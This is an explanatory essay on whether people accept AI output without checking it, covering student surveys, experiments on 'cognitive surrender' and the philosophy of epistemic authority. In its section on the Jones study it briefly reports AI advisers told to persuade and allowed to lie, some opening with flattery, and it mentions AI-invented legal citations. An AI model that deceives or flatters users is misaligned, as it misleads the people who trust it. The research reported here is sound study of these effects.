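# Does accepting AI output as truth threaten human thinking and the purpose of education?

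## What exactly is the worry?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude produce text, pictures and code on request, and most students in rich countries now use them for schoolwork. Many teachers and students fear that people accept this output as true without checking it, that the habit weakens thinking, and that schooling loses its point once a machine can do the assignments.

In *Help! AI stole my students' brains!*, published in University Affairs, an instructor describes a small example from a first-year course in premodern global history. Students had to ask Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, for a map and keep adjusting the request until the map was accurate. Although the assignment warned that AI could produce maps full of errors, students accepted maps that labelled Africa as Australia, put India in Europe and marked oceans as continents. By the instructor's estimate,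 only about a quarter of those who attempted the task noticed a problem. On the final exam, the instructor gave the class a Copilot map of trade routes around 500 BCE and asked for six errors, and nearly everyone answered well.

So most of these students could recognise bad geography but hadn't looked for it. This is one instructor's account of one class, and errors are much easier to spot when students are told in an exam question that there are some. It's also a little unclear what the students believed, since someone who never looks at a map forms no opinion about where it puts Africa. But they trusted Copilot enough not to look, and that trust alarmed the instructor.

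### Three claims

The worry combines three claims: people believe AI output too readily, their ability to think declines, and education loses its purpose. Any of these could be true without the others, though people often argue as if one implied the rest.

The map class shows deference without lost competence, since the students still had the knowledge they failed to use.

Competence could suffer even in someone who never defers to AI. In *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026), RAND Corporation researcher Heather Schwartz worries about students losing what she calls first-draft thinking, such as starting on a blank page or a maths problem with no steps yet. She says that even an excellent chatbot explanation of how to begin may take that step away from the student. A student who checks every line of the explanation and finds it correct still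 gets no practice at starting.

A comment in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, a UK survey by Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), illustrates the worry about the purpose of education. An undergraduate feels that people now see creative subjects as less important because anyone can generate images, music and art with AI. The problem is that the skill seems to matter less, and nothing in the comment implies that the student trusts AI or draws any worse than before.

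The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test deference by giving people wrong AI output and counting how many accept it, and they can test competence by seeing how well people work without the AI. No experiment can settle the claim about purpose, because it depends partly on what education is for.

### How a chatbot produces text, and some terms

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The system picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can verify. Many chatbots can also search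 the web or run code before answering.

A language model's basic process for generating text has no separate step that checks a sentence against the world, so a false answer can sound as confident as a true one. The American Historical Association (2026) calls AI simulations of the past "fabrications based on statistical patterns", which is a fair description of the mechanism but doesn't establish how often the output is right. A model needs a great deal of correct information to predict text well, and only testing can show where that information is missing.

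Deference means believing something because a source says so, without judging the matter oneself. It isn't wrong in itself, and most people defer to their doctor about their blood test. Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce mental effort. The two often occur together, but a lawyer who has a chatbot draft a letter and then checks every sentence has offloaded the drafting without deferring.

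Cognitive competence is the ability to reason, judge and solve problems in some domain, and it includes knowing when one does not know. Stephenson and Armstrong summarise a study that shows why the definition includes this awareness. Researchers gave medical students virtual patients to diagnose, with or without an AI tool and with or without feedback from lecturers. Students who had the AI tool and no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident.

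Researchers can't observe competence directly, so they usually measure unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task without AI. A good essay written with a chatbot is evidence of what the student and the chatbot can do together.

### False output, and true output without understanding

AI has become better at drawing maps, though it still makes mistakes. After a middle school in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its students an agenda containing a ridiculous AI-made map, Gizmodo asked the major chatbots for maps of the United States, and ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all produced accurate ones. But Fortune (2026) describes a teacher training session in Charleston, South Carolina, at which an AI tool drew a world map that spelled Mali "Mail" and labeled Egypt "Sopth". The instructor recommended the demonstration as a way to stop children from trusting AI too much. It may work for a while,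 but pupils who distrust AI because of such mistakes will have no reason to distrust it once it stops making them.

The worry therefore comes in two versions. People may believe false output, or they may accept true output without understanding it. In the second version, they have the right answer but cannot explain it, apply it to the next case, or tell that a different answer would have been wrong. A marker who sees only the answer will still give it full credit. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026) calls it "unproductive success" when a student reaches a correct result without the struggle that builds understanding.

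An essay from the Goethe-Institut's *When AI threatens knowledge* goes further and argues that fluency is a greater danger than error, because people can correct mistakes but stop being sceptical when a text follows the form of a good argument so well. The essay offers no measurements, and it dismisses all AI interpretations of texts as hollow, which seems too quick when some of them are good. But its point about fluency still holds, because readers have long used clumsy writing as a rough sign of clumsy thought, and chatbots have made that sign much less useful.

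Better AI reduces one version of the worry but increases the other. As errors become rarer, there is less false output to accept, but checking also finds fewer mistakes, so people have more reason to stop thinking about the answers at all. The two versions also make each other worse. Open Forum's *The illusion of competence* (2026) points out that it is hard to judge an answer about the Second World War without knowing much about the war. A student who collects correct answers for three years but learns little from them is poorly prepared to spot a wrong one.

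### Writing and ELIZA

The complaint about true words without understanding is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that learners will stop exercising their memories, rely on external marks, and seem to know a great deal while knowing very little. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer questions. Chatbots can, but Thamus's objection applies to them almost word for word. So does the obvious reply that writing has also let people think things they could never have held in their heads.

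People have misplaced their trust in conversational programs since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few lines with it. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could treat patients. These responses disturbed Weizenbaum, who later argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers could do them. ELIZA had no knowledge to offer, so its users' reactions show how readily people credit a machine with understanding.

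### How many students use AI, and what people fear

The largest survey comes from PISA, the test for 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students took it in 2025. In OECD countries, 46% of students use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that only 14% never or almost never use them for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire.

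American figures vary with the question asked. A Pew Research Center study found that 54% of 13-to-17-year-olds had used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) gives 70%. Of the 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 94% have used generative AI to help with assessed work. Most of that use is fairly mild, and the most common is getting a concept explained. But 12% have put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% two years earlier.

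Students' use of AI and their worry about it have grown together. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports on a RAND survey with 1,214 respondents. By December 2025, 62% of students were using AI for homework and 67% said that more AI use for schoolwork harms critical thinking, according to MeriTalk SLG. Prothero reports that the share of middle school students concerned about their own critical thinking rose from 48% to 68% in ten months, while the share using AI for homework rose from 30% in May to 46% in December. One of the UK undergraduates wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all." Still, 49% of the undergraduates said AI had improved their student experience, while 16% said it had made it worse.

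The newest survey, *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), covered 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates and 1,003 other US college students between June and September 2026. Of the Dartmouth students, 92% agreed that using AI harms writing skills. Students also reported far more harmful use by their peers than by themselves. They must be either understating their own misuse or exaggerating their peers', which makes it risky to rely on what students say about themselves.

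Teachers are pessimistic too, and university faculty most of all. Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026) polled a representative sample of 545 US school teachers. Of these, 54% think AI makes critical thinking harder to learn. Asked about its effect on education, 40% call it negative, 9% call it positive, and about half see a mixture. AAC&U and Elon University (2026) surveyed 1,057 US college and university faculty, of whom 95% expect students to over-rely on AI and 90% expect weaker critical thinking. Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* calls the survey "non-scientific", so its percentages may not hold for faculty in general. It also records a fear that AI will erode the value of a diploma, a concern about the purpose of education that the school surveys mostly miss.

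All of this is opinion. Schwartz, who co-directs the RAND panel, told Prothero as much: "Just thinking it harms your critical thinking isn't proof".

### How to read the evidence

Test scores are better evidence than opinions, but they can also mislead. In PISA 2025, students who never or almost never use AI to draft writing assignments averaged 509 in science, while those who do so every day or almost every day averaged 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). This is a correlation, meaning that the two things tend to go together. AI may have lowered the scores, students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more, or a third factor, such as boredom with school, may have caused both the AI use and the low scores.

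The detailed OECD data give some reason to suspect a mixture of causes. Students who don't use AI to summarise texts or research new topics score highest, but those who use it for these tasks between once a month and twice a week outscore those who do so twice a year or less. If each use did a little damage, the rare users should score higher than the moderate ones. The OECD says the results may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it.

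Researchers often express a gap in standard deviations to judge how large it is. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The OECD originally set PISA's scale so that one standard deviation was about 100 points. The 28-point gap is therefore 0.28 standard deviations, and a typical student from the never-use group would outscore roughly 61% of the daily users. The OECD also equates 20 points with about a year of schooling, which makes such gaps easier to picture, but readers may wrongly conclude that using the chatbot caused students to lose a year of learning.

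Some studies report odds ratios instead. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the Ipsos poll, 47% of high school teachers called AI's effect on education negative, which gives odds of 47 to 53, or 0.89. Among elementary teachers, 32% did, which gives odds of 32 to 68, or 0.47. Dividing 0.89 by 0.47 gives an odds ratio of about 1.9, where 1 would mean no difference. The high school percentage is only about one and a half times the elementary one, so reading the ratio as "nearly twice as likely" overstates the gap.

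People who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by using something like a coin toss to decide who gets AI, so the groups differ at the start only by chance and a large later difference probably comes from the AI. Open Forum describes one from Turkey in which high school students solved maths problems better with an AI assistant, then did badly once the researchers removed it. But most experiments are short, and nobody can randomly assign children to ten years of schooling with or without chatbots. The method works better for studying quick decisions, including what the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

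## Do people accept AI answers without checking them?

Psychologists were studying misplaced trust in machines long before chatbots. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Much of the early research concerned pilots and their cockpit computers. Automation bias can lead a pilot to shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, which is an error of commission, or to miss a fault the computer didn't flag, which is an error of omission. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer such errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy.

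People can also trust algorithms too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people often abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when its forecasts were still more accurate than a human's.

UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes an experiment in which Colin Holbrook's team had participants control a simulated armed drone. Participants saw eight photos of targets for less than a second each, with a symbol marking each target as an ally or an enemy, and then had to recall how one of them was marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Although the researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong, about two-thirds changed their minds when it disagreed. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

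A chatbot will answer almost any question and explain its answer, while the robot could offer an opinion on only one question. The older findings might therefore understate how readily people accept a chatbot's answers.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people accept AI answers without checking them, using seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed to invite quick mistakes. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Psychologists often call quick, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Shaw and Nave treat AI as a System 3, outside the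 head, which can supply an answer before a person has done much thinking of either kind, though their results don't depend on that theory.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a chat window. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

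People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% right when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. Average confidence was 77.0% with the assistant and 65.3% without it. People who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

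The accuracy figures include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Anyone who followed faulty advice got the puzzle wrong, so people can't have solved more than about 20% of the puzzles on which they consulted a faulty assistant. Their overall accuracy was 31.5%, so they must have solved at least 44% of the puzzles they did without asking, which is close to the rate for the group without AI. Accuracy therefore fell mostly on the puzzles where people asked, and it fell there by much more than the 14-point drop in the averages.

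The 79.8% figure may overstate the assistant's influence, though. The faulty answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Shaw says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that people generally give either the tempting answer or the correct one, so perhaps two-thirds of those who followed the faulty assistant would have given the same answer without it. Some of them had probably arrived at "10 cents" on their own and then saw the same answer from the chatbot.

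Shaw and Nave count a trial as cognitive surrender whenever someone consulted a faulty assistant and gave its answer. Across the three studies, 73.2% of the trials with faulty advice met that definition. The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the assistant changed people's answers. But Shaw and Nave didn't observe how hard anyone thought, so the surrender rate is weaker evidence that people stopped thinking, and is better treated as an upper limit on how often they did in those trials.

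### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle that everybody did without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among those who consulted the assistant at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People with a time limit and a correct assistant still did far better than people working alone without a time limit. People followed faulty advice about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

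In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. These people rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they got only 45.5% right when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the puzzle they did alone. Because the same people received both money and feedback, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

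Some people resisted wrong answers much better than others. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, also did better with a faulty assistant. In Study 1, this was partly because they opened the chat less often. Once they had opened it, they weren't reliably more sceptical than anyone else. Across all three studies, though, they did reject wrong answers more often. About a third of the people in Study 2 used the assistant once or never, and they scored about as well as people without it.

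### How accurate does the AI have to be?

The Study 1 results also make it possible to estimate when access to AI helps. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the AI gives the correct answer. Average accuracy with AI, in per cent, is then

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 31.5 + 39.5p

People with access to the assistant would match the 45.8% that people scored alone if the assistant were right about 36% of the time (p = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36). An assistant that got six out of ten puzzles wrong would therefore still have raised the average score slightly. The assistant in the experiment was right about half the time, and people with access to it averaged about 51%, five points more than people without it. Their confidence rose twice as much as their scores.

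The same calculation works for Study 3.

| | Correct without AI | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 0.36 |
| Study 3, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 0.31 |
| Study 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 0.53 |

Careful people need a better assistant because they get more answers right on their own, and following the AI can replace those with wrong ones. The Study 3 figures are less precise because each participant did only one puzzle without AI.

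This calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever p is, which is probably false. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives an average of 69%. People who knew how good it was would presumably ask it more often and score higher, but they would also check less and so accept a larger share of its few errors. If people noticed that an assistant was usually wrong, they might stop using it, and it would then do less harm than the formula implies. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for drug doses.

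Someone who copied every answer without thinking would score 100p, which is higher than the formula gives once p passes about 0.52. With a very accurate assistant, the participants' main mistake would have been consulting it too rarely. Nave told The Capitol Forum that surrendering to AI makes sense when it is right. But it is difficult to know when it is right, and whether deference is reasonable depends on more than an average score.

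### Losing "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also suspend judgment, which means declining to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI affects this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

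In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so Study 1b replaced it with recorded wrong answers. In that study, people answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it.

People in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, but the share of correct answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it. Some people must have given up a right answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one, because the share would not have dropped if the AI had misled only people who would have answered incorrectly anyway.

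Putting money at stake helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined to answer by saying "I don't know". In Study 2 this had no significant effect on how often they declined, but they asked the AI slightly less often and were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. In Study 3 the researchers repeated the payment rule with every question, and the rate of declining rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among those without it. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically, as many search engines now do, and with money at stake people declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% when they saw no AI answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but the effects of money and AI were more or less independent.

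Under the payment rule in Study 2, the average person with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for the average person without it. Someone who answered "I don't know" to all six would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. Their confidence figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold and believed the AI. Under this payment rule, it makes sense to answer whenever an answer seems more likely right than wrong, and participants with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If the simpler explanation is right, their mistake was trusting the AI about film details, and they had no obvious way of knowing it was bad at those.

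### Does experience teach people to distrust a bad adviser?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people notice that an adviser is unreliable after a few wrong answers. These experiments come closest to an independent check on Shaw and Nave's idea. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, so the researchers knew what each person thought before getting any advice. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser argued for the correct answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, and always disagreed with the participant on the fifth.

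When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied less on an AI that had been wrong. On the fifth question, 95% switched to the AI's answer if its previous four had been right, and 61% did if all four had been wrong. In the second experiment, without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

The participants had been unsure about these questions. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, it still changed the minds of 38% of the people it had previously advised well and 48% of those it had advised badly, a difference that could easily be chance. With feedback, it changed the minds of 67% of those it had advised well and 21% of those it had advised badly.

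Shaw suggested to The Capitol Forum that people may surrender to AI gradually. Someone gets good code from a chatbot, comes to trust it, and then relies on it for things it does less reliably. That's plausible, but Jones and colleagues found that trust in the AI was high from the start, with little room to grow. In the first conversation of their fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Across all the conversations, the figures were 83% and 65%. Still, five conversations in under an hour can't show how trust changes over several months.

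The high rates come partly from the study's design, because the researchers instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to lie, and didn't pay participants for correct answers. Participants did check the AI's answers in the sense of questioning them. They asked probing questions in about half of the conversations and openly disagreed in almost a third. Those who changed their minds after an argument were persuaded rather than simply deferring. The AI was better at arguing than they were at spotting mistakes. People who rated themselves as experienced in the subject were no harder to persuade, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder.

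### Why do people go along with it?

Researchers usually point to saved effort, fluent writing and the appearance of authority.

Avoiding effort is a better explanation for people's deference to AI on the puzzles than on the film questions. Most people can do the arithmetic in a bat-and-ball problem but would rather not, and a chatbot spares them the trouble. This fits the finding that payment and feedback made people more careful. But people can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen, however hard they think. In the last film experiment, they didn't have to ask for the AI's answer, so laziness about asking can't explain their deference either.

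Fluency, or at least the presence of an explanation, clearly affects whether people accept an AI's answer. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a message stating the AI's answer with no argument. It changed 17% of minds, compared with 42% for a full conversation. The message alone is the purer test of deference, and most people resisted it when they already felt sure. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review other experiments that point the same way. Explanations can make people rely more on an AI's answers whether they are right or wrong, while links to sources make people rely less on wrong ones. The reviewers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. But the conversations contained more than fluent prose. The AI advisers used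 mathematics and replied to objections, and those that began with flattery succeeded more often, although nobody has shown that the flattery was the cause.

The evidence on why people treat AI as an authority is less clear. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people defer to AI partly because its human-like qualities make it seem to have the abilities a task requires. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like cues cause surrender. The drone experiment did vary them, and according to UC Merced a human-looking android had only marginally more influence than a box-like robot. So people may trust the machine because it is a machine. The gap between AI and human advisers fits this idea, since 94% of the people advised by an AI correctly guessed that it was an AI. But the AI's messages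 were about four times as long as the humans', and the human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand, so a comparison with human experts would be fairer.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because someone who is saving effort might check more carefully when the stakes are higher, but someone who sincerely believes the AI knows best has no reason to.

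### From the laboratory to daily life

These experiments exposed people to far more errors than a good chatbot would today. The assistant was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's studies and almost always wrong about the films. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on their questions. All three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the others right.

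The researchers built in errors because people who check a correct AI answer and people who don't will usually write the same thing, so only wrong answers reveal the difference. The experiments therefore provide some evidence of how people treat AI output, but almost no evidence of how often it misleads them in practice. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right, though it would be surprising if they deferred less to a more accurate AI.

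For similar reasons, the use of old or weak models matters less than it may seem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the researchers dictated its mistakes, and a newer model would have delivered them at least as smoothly. Jones and colleagues switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 partway through. GPT-5 flattered people much less and never conceded in 702 conversations, and it persuaded 83% of people in the comparison with human advisers.

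The low stakes are a more serious limitation. Ten or twenty cents is little reason to think hard, and even these sums had some effect. The drone experiment suggests that a grave subject isn't enough by itself to make people think hard. Before they began, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and the aftermath of a drone strike, and their later answers indicated that they took the task seriously. But it was still a simulation. Blanchard and colleagues note real cases in which courts in several jurisdictions punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. Those lawyers had professional reputations to lose and could have looked the citations up. These cases show that high stakes don't always make people check, but they can't show how common this is, because there is no count of the lawyers who caught such errors before filing.

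Laboratory studies also remove most of the ordinary ways of checking. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted looking things up. "Without checking" in these studies therefore mostly means without working the problem out again. At home, people can open a link, ask a friend or try another chatbot, but whether they do is a separate question. Blanchard and colleagues complain that researchers often blur the differences between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies Blanchard and colleagues review measure reliance, far fewer measure doubt or checking, and few studies measure these directly in real settings.

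One study in their review found a result that a general tendency to surrender to AI doesn't predict. Members of the public used chatbots to work out what might be wrong with a patient and what kind of care to seek. The chatbots did well when researchers tested them alone, but the people using them did worse than the chatbots and no better than people relying on their usual resources. If these people had handed the case to the chatbot and accepted its answer, they should have scored about as well as it did alone. Perhaps they left out details or ignored good advice.

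Together, the experiments suggest that people usually go along with an AI's answer when they don't already have a confident one, and become much warier only when somebody shows them that it has been wrong. Unlike the history students who accepted absurd maps, someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may be unable to find the errors even when told to look.

There is some indirect field evidence about students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The effect varied with age and supervision, and the paper interprets this pattern as cognitive surrender "at population scale". That may be right, but students can also copy an answer just to finish their homework, without caring whether it's true. They would learn just as little, and teaching them to be more sceptical of AI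 wouldn't help.

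## When is it reasonable to take an AI's word?

People know most of what they know because somebody told them. Hardly anyone has measured the distance to the sun, and everybody relies on other people for their own date of birth. Experts depend on others too. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for all of it. He concluded that insisting on thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

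The people who followed a chatbot about the colour of a cartoon turtle weren't unreasonable just for taking its word; the problem was that the chatbot was a bad source.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considered how a novice can choose between rival experts. Novices usually can't follow an expert's reasoning well enough to judge it, so Goldman listed indirect evidence they can use: how well each expert answers the other side's arguments, whether other experts agree, what credentials each expert has, what interests or biases might distort their views, and how often they have been right before. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that people now face a very similar choice between rival AI systems.

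Some of this evidence is nearly worthless for judging chatbots. A novice can learn little from a chatbot's skill in argument, since the AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments argued well for wrong answers. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems if they learned from much the same text. Goldman similarly argued that a guru's followers add no support to the guru's claims if they would have believed anything the guru said.

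People can check an expert's track record without sharing the expertise. In Goldman's example, someone who can't predict an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Track records are easier to get for AI than for people, because a researcher can test a chatbot on 10,000 questions with known answers, far more than a professor would agree to answer. But it is hard to know which other questions the record applies to. A tax lawyer who gets the hard questions right will almost certainly get the easy ones right, but a chatbot that passes a law exam may still cite a case that doesn't exist. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to trust more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new problem.

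### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than oneself to know the truth on some subject. Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority* that a source is always an authority for a particular person, on a particular subject, at a particular time. A parent can be an authority on algebra for a small child without being an expert. Someone who is right 80% of the time is hardly an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. And a doctor who has always given good advice stops being an authority once she tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day.

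Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) shaped the current debate about how to respond to an authority. She argues for preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons instead of being added to them. Suppose a patient thinks her rash is allergic, and a dermatologist tells her it is fungal. On Zagzebski's view, the patient should believe it is fungal because the dermatologist thinks so. She may remember why she suspected an allergy, but those reasons should no longer affect what she believes.

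The main argument for preemption is the track-record argument, which Zagzebski adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a dermatologist is right about 90% of rashes and her patient about 50%. If the patient always adopts the dermatologist's view, he will be right 90% of the time too. If he mixes in his own opinion, he will sometimes disagree with the dermatologist, and when he does he will usually be wrong. The same goes for degrees of confidence. Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* gives the example of an authority who is 78% confident of something that a layperson has reasons to doubt. If the layperson gives those doubts any weight, he will end up less than 78% confident, even though the authority's figure was more likely to be right.

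The track-record argument works against people who mix in their own opinion every time. It doesn't show that people do worse if they depart from the authority's view only when they have good reason to think they know something the authority doesn't. Popowicz contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about particles with seeing a doctor. A layperson has no evidence about quarks that Higgs lacked, while a patient has felt the symptoms and knows which risks she would accept.

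Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees no comet. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, two defenders of preemption whom Jäger discusses, reply that the question no longer falls within the astronomer's authority, because the layperson can answer it equally well. Jäger finds this odd, since by the same reasoning the astronomer would also lose her authority over the question if the layperson did see the comet.

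Zagzebski's view extends easily to machines. According to Anne Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls this extension AI preemptionism. Lange rejects it but grants that it has strong appeal, because some AI systems are very accurate in narrow domains and never get tired.

### Lange's alternative

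Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption apply more strongly to AI. One is that authorities can overlook something a layperson knows. An AI's impressive record may lead users to assume it has already considered whatever they could add.

Another objection is that people can get stuck with bad authorities, because they use what those authorities taught them to decide whom to trust. Lange thinks AI makes this worse, since it can shape what people read without their noticing and doesn't hesitate the way an unsure human does. Jäger points out that cult leaders and quacks aren't really in a better position to know, so they aren't authorities under Zagzebski's principle. This answers the objection to the principle, but it doesn't help people who can't tell a quack from a doctor.

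The remaining objection is that people who give up their own reasons should get other reasons in return. A doctor who drops her own diagnosis for a program's unexplained one has no grounds for it except the program's track record. This objection applies more to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give as many reasons as anyone wants. Those reasons may not be what produced the answer, but a doctor can still judge whether they are good.

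Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the user weighs the AI's output together with their own reasons. In practice, the user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself.
- Evidence suggests that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

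This position differs less from preemption than the names suggest. A preemptionist can say that an AI outside its domain, or one that keeps making errors, isn't an authority on the question. When two equally good authorities disagree, there is no single view to adopt. Only the user's independent reason clearly separates the two positions, though the comet example shows that some preemptionists try to allow for that too. When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user and Zagzebski's user give the same answer.

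A preemptionist and someone who holds the total evidence view can still differ in how sure they are. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes/no questions in some field and a user working alone is right on 80%. Assume that their mistakes are unrelated and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. A preemptionist would be 95% sure of the AI's answer whatever she had thought. On the total evidence view, she should combine the odds of the AI being right, 19 to 1, with her own, 4 to 1. If they agree, the odds that the answer is correct are 76 to 1, or 98.7%. If they disagree, the odds favour the AI's answer by 19 to 4, or 82.6%.

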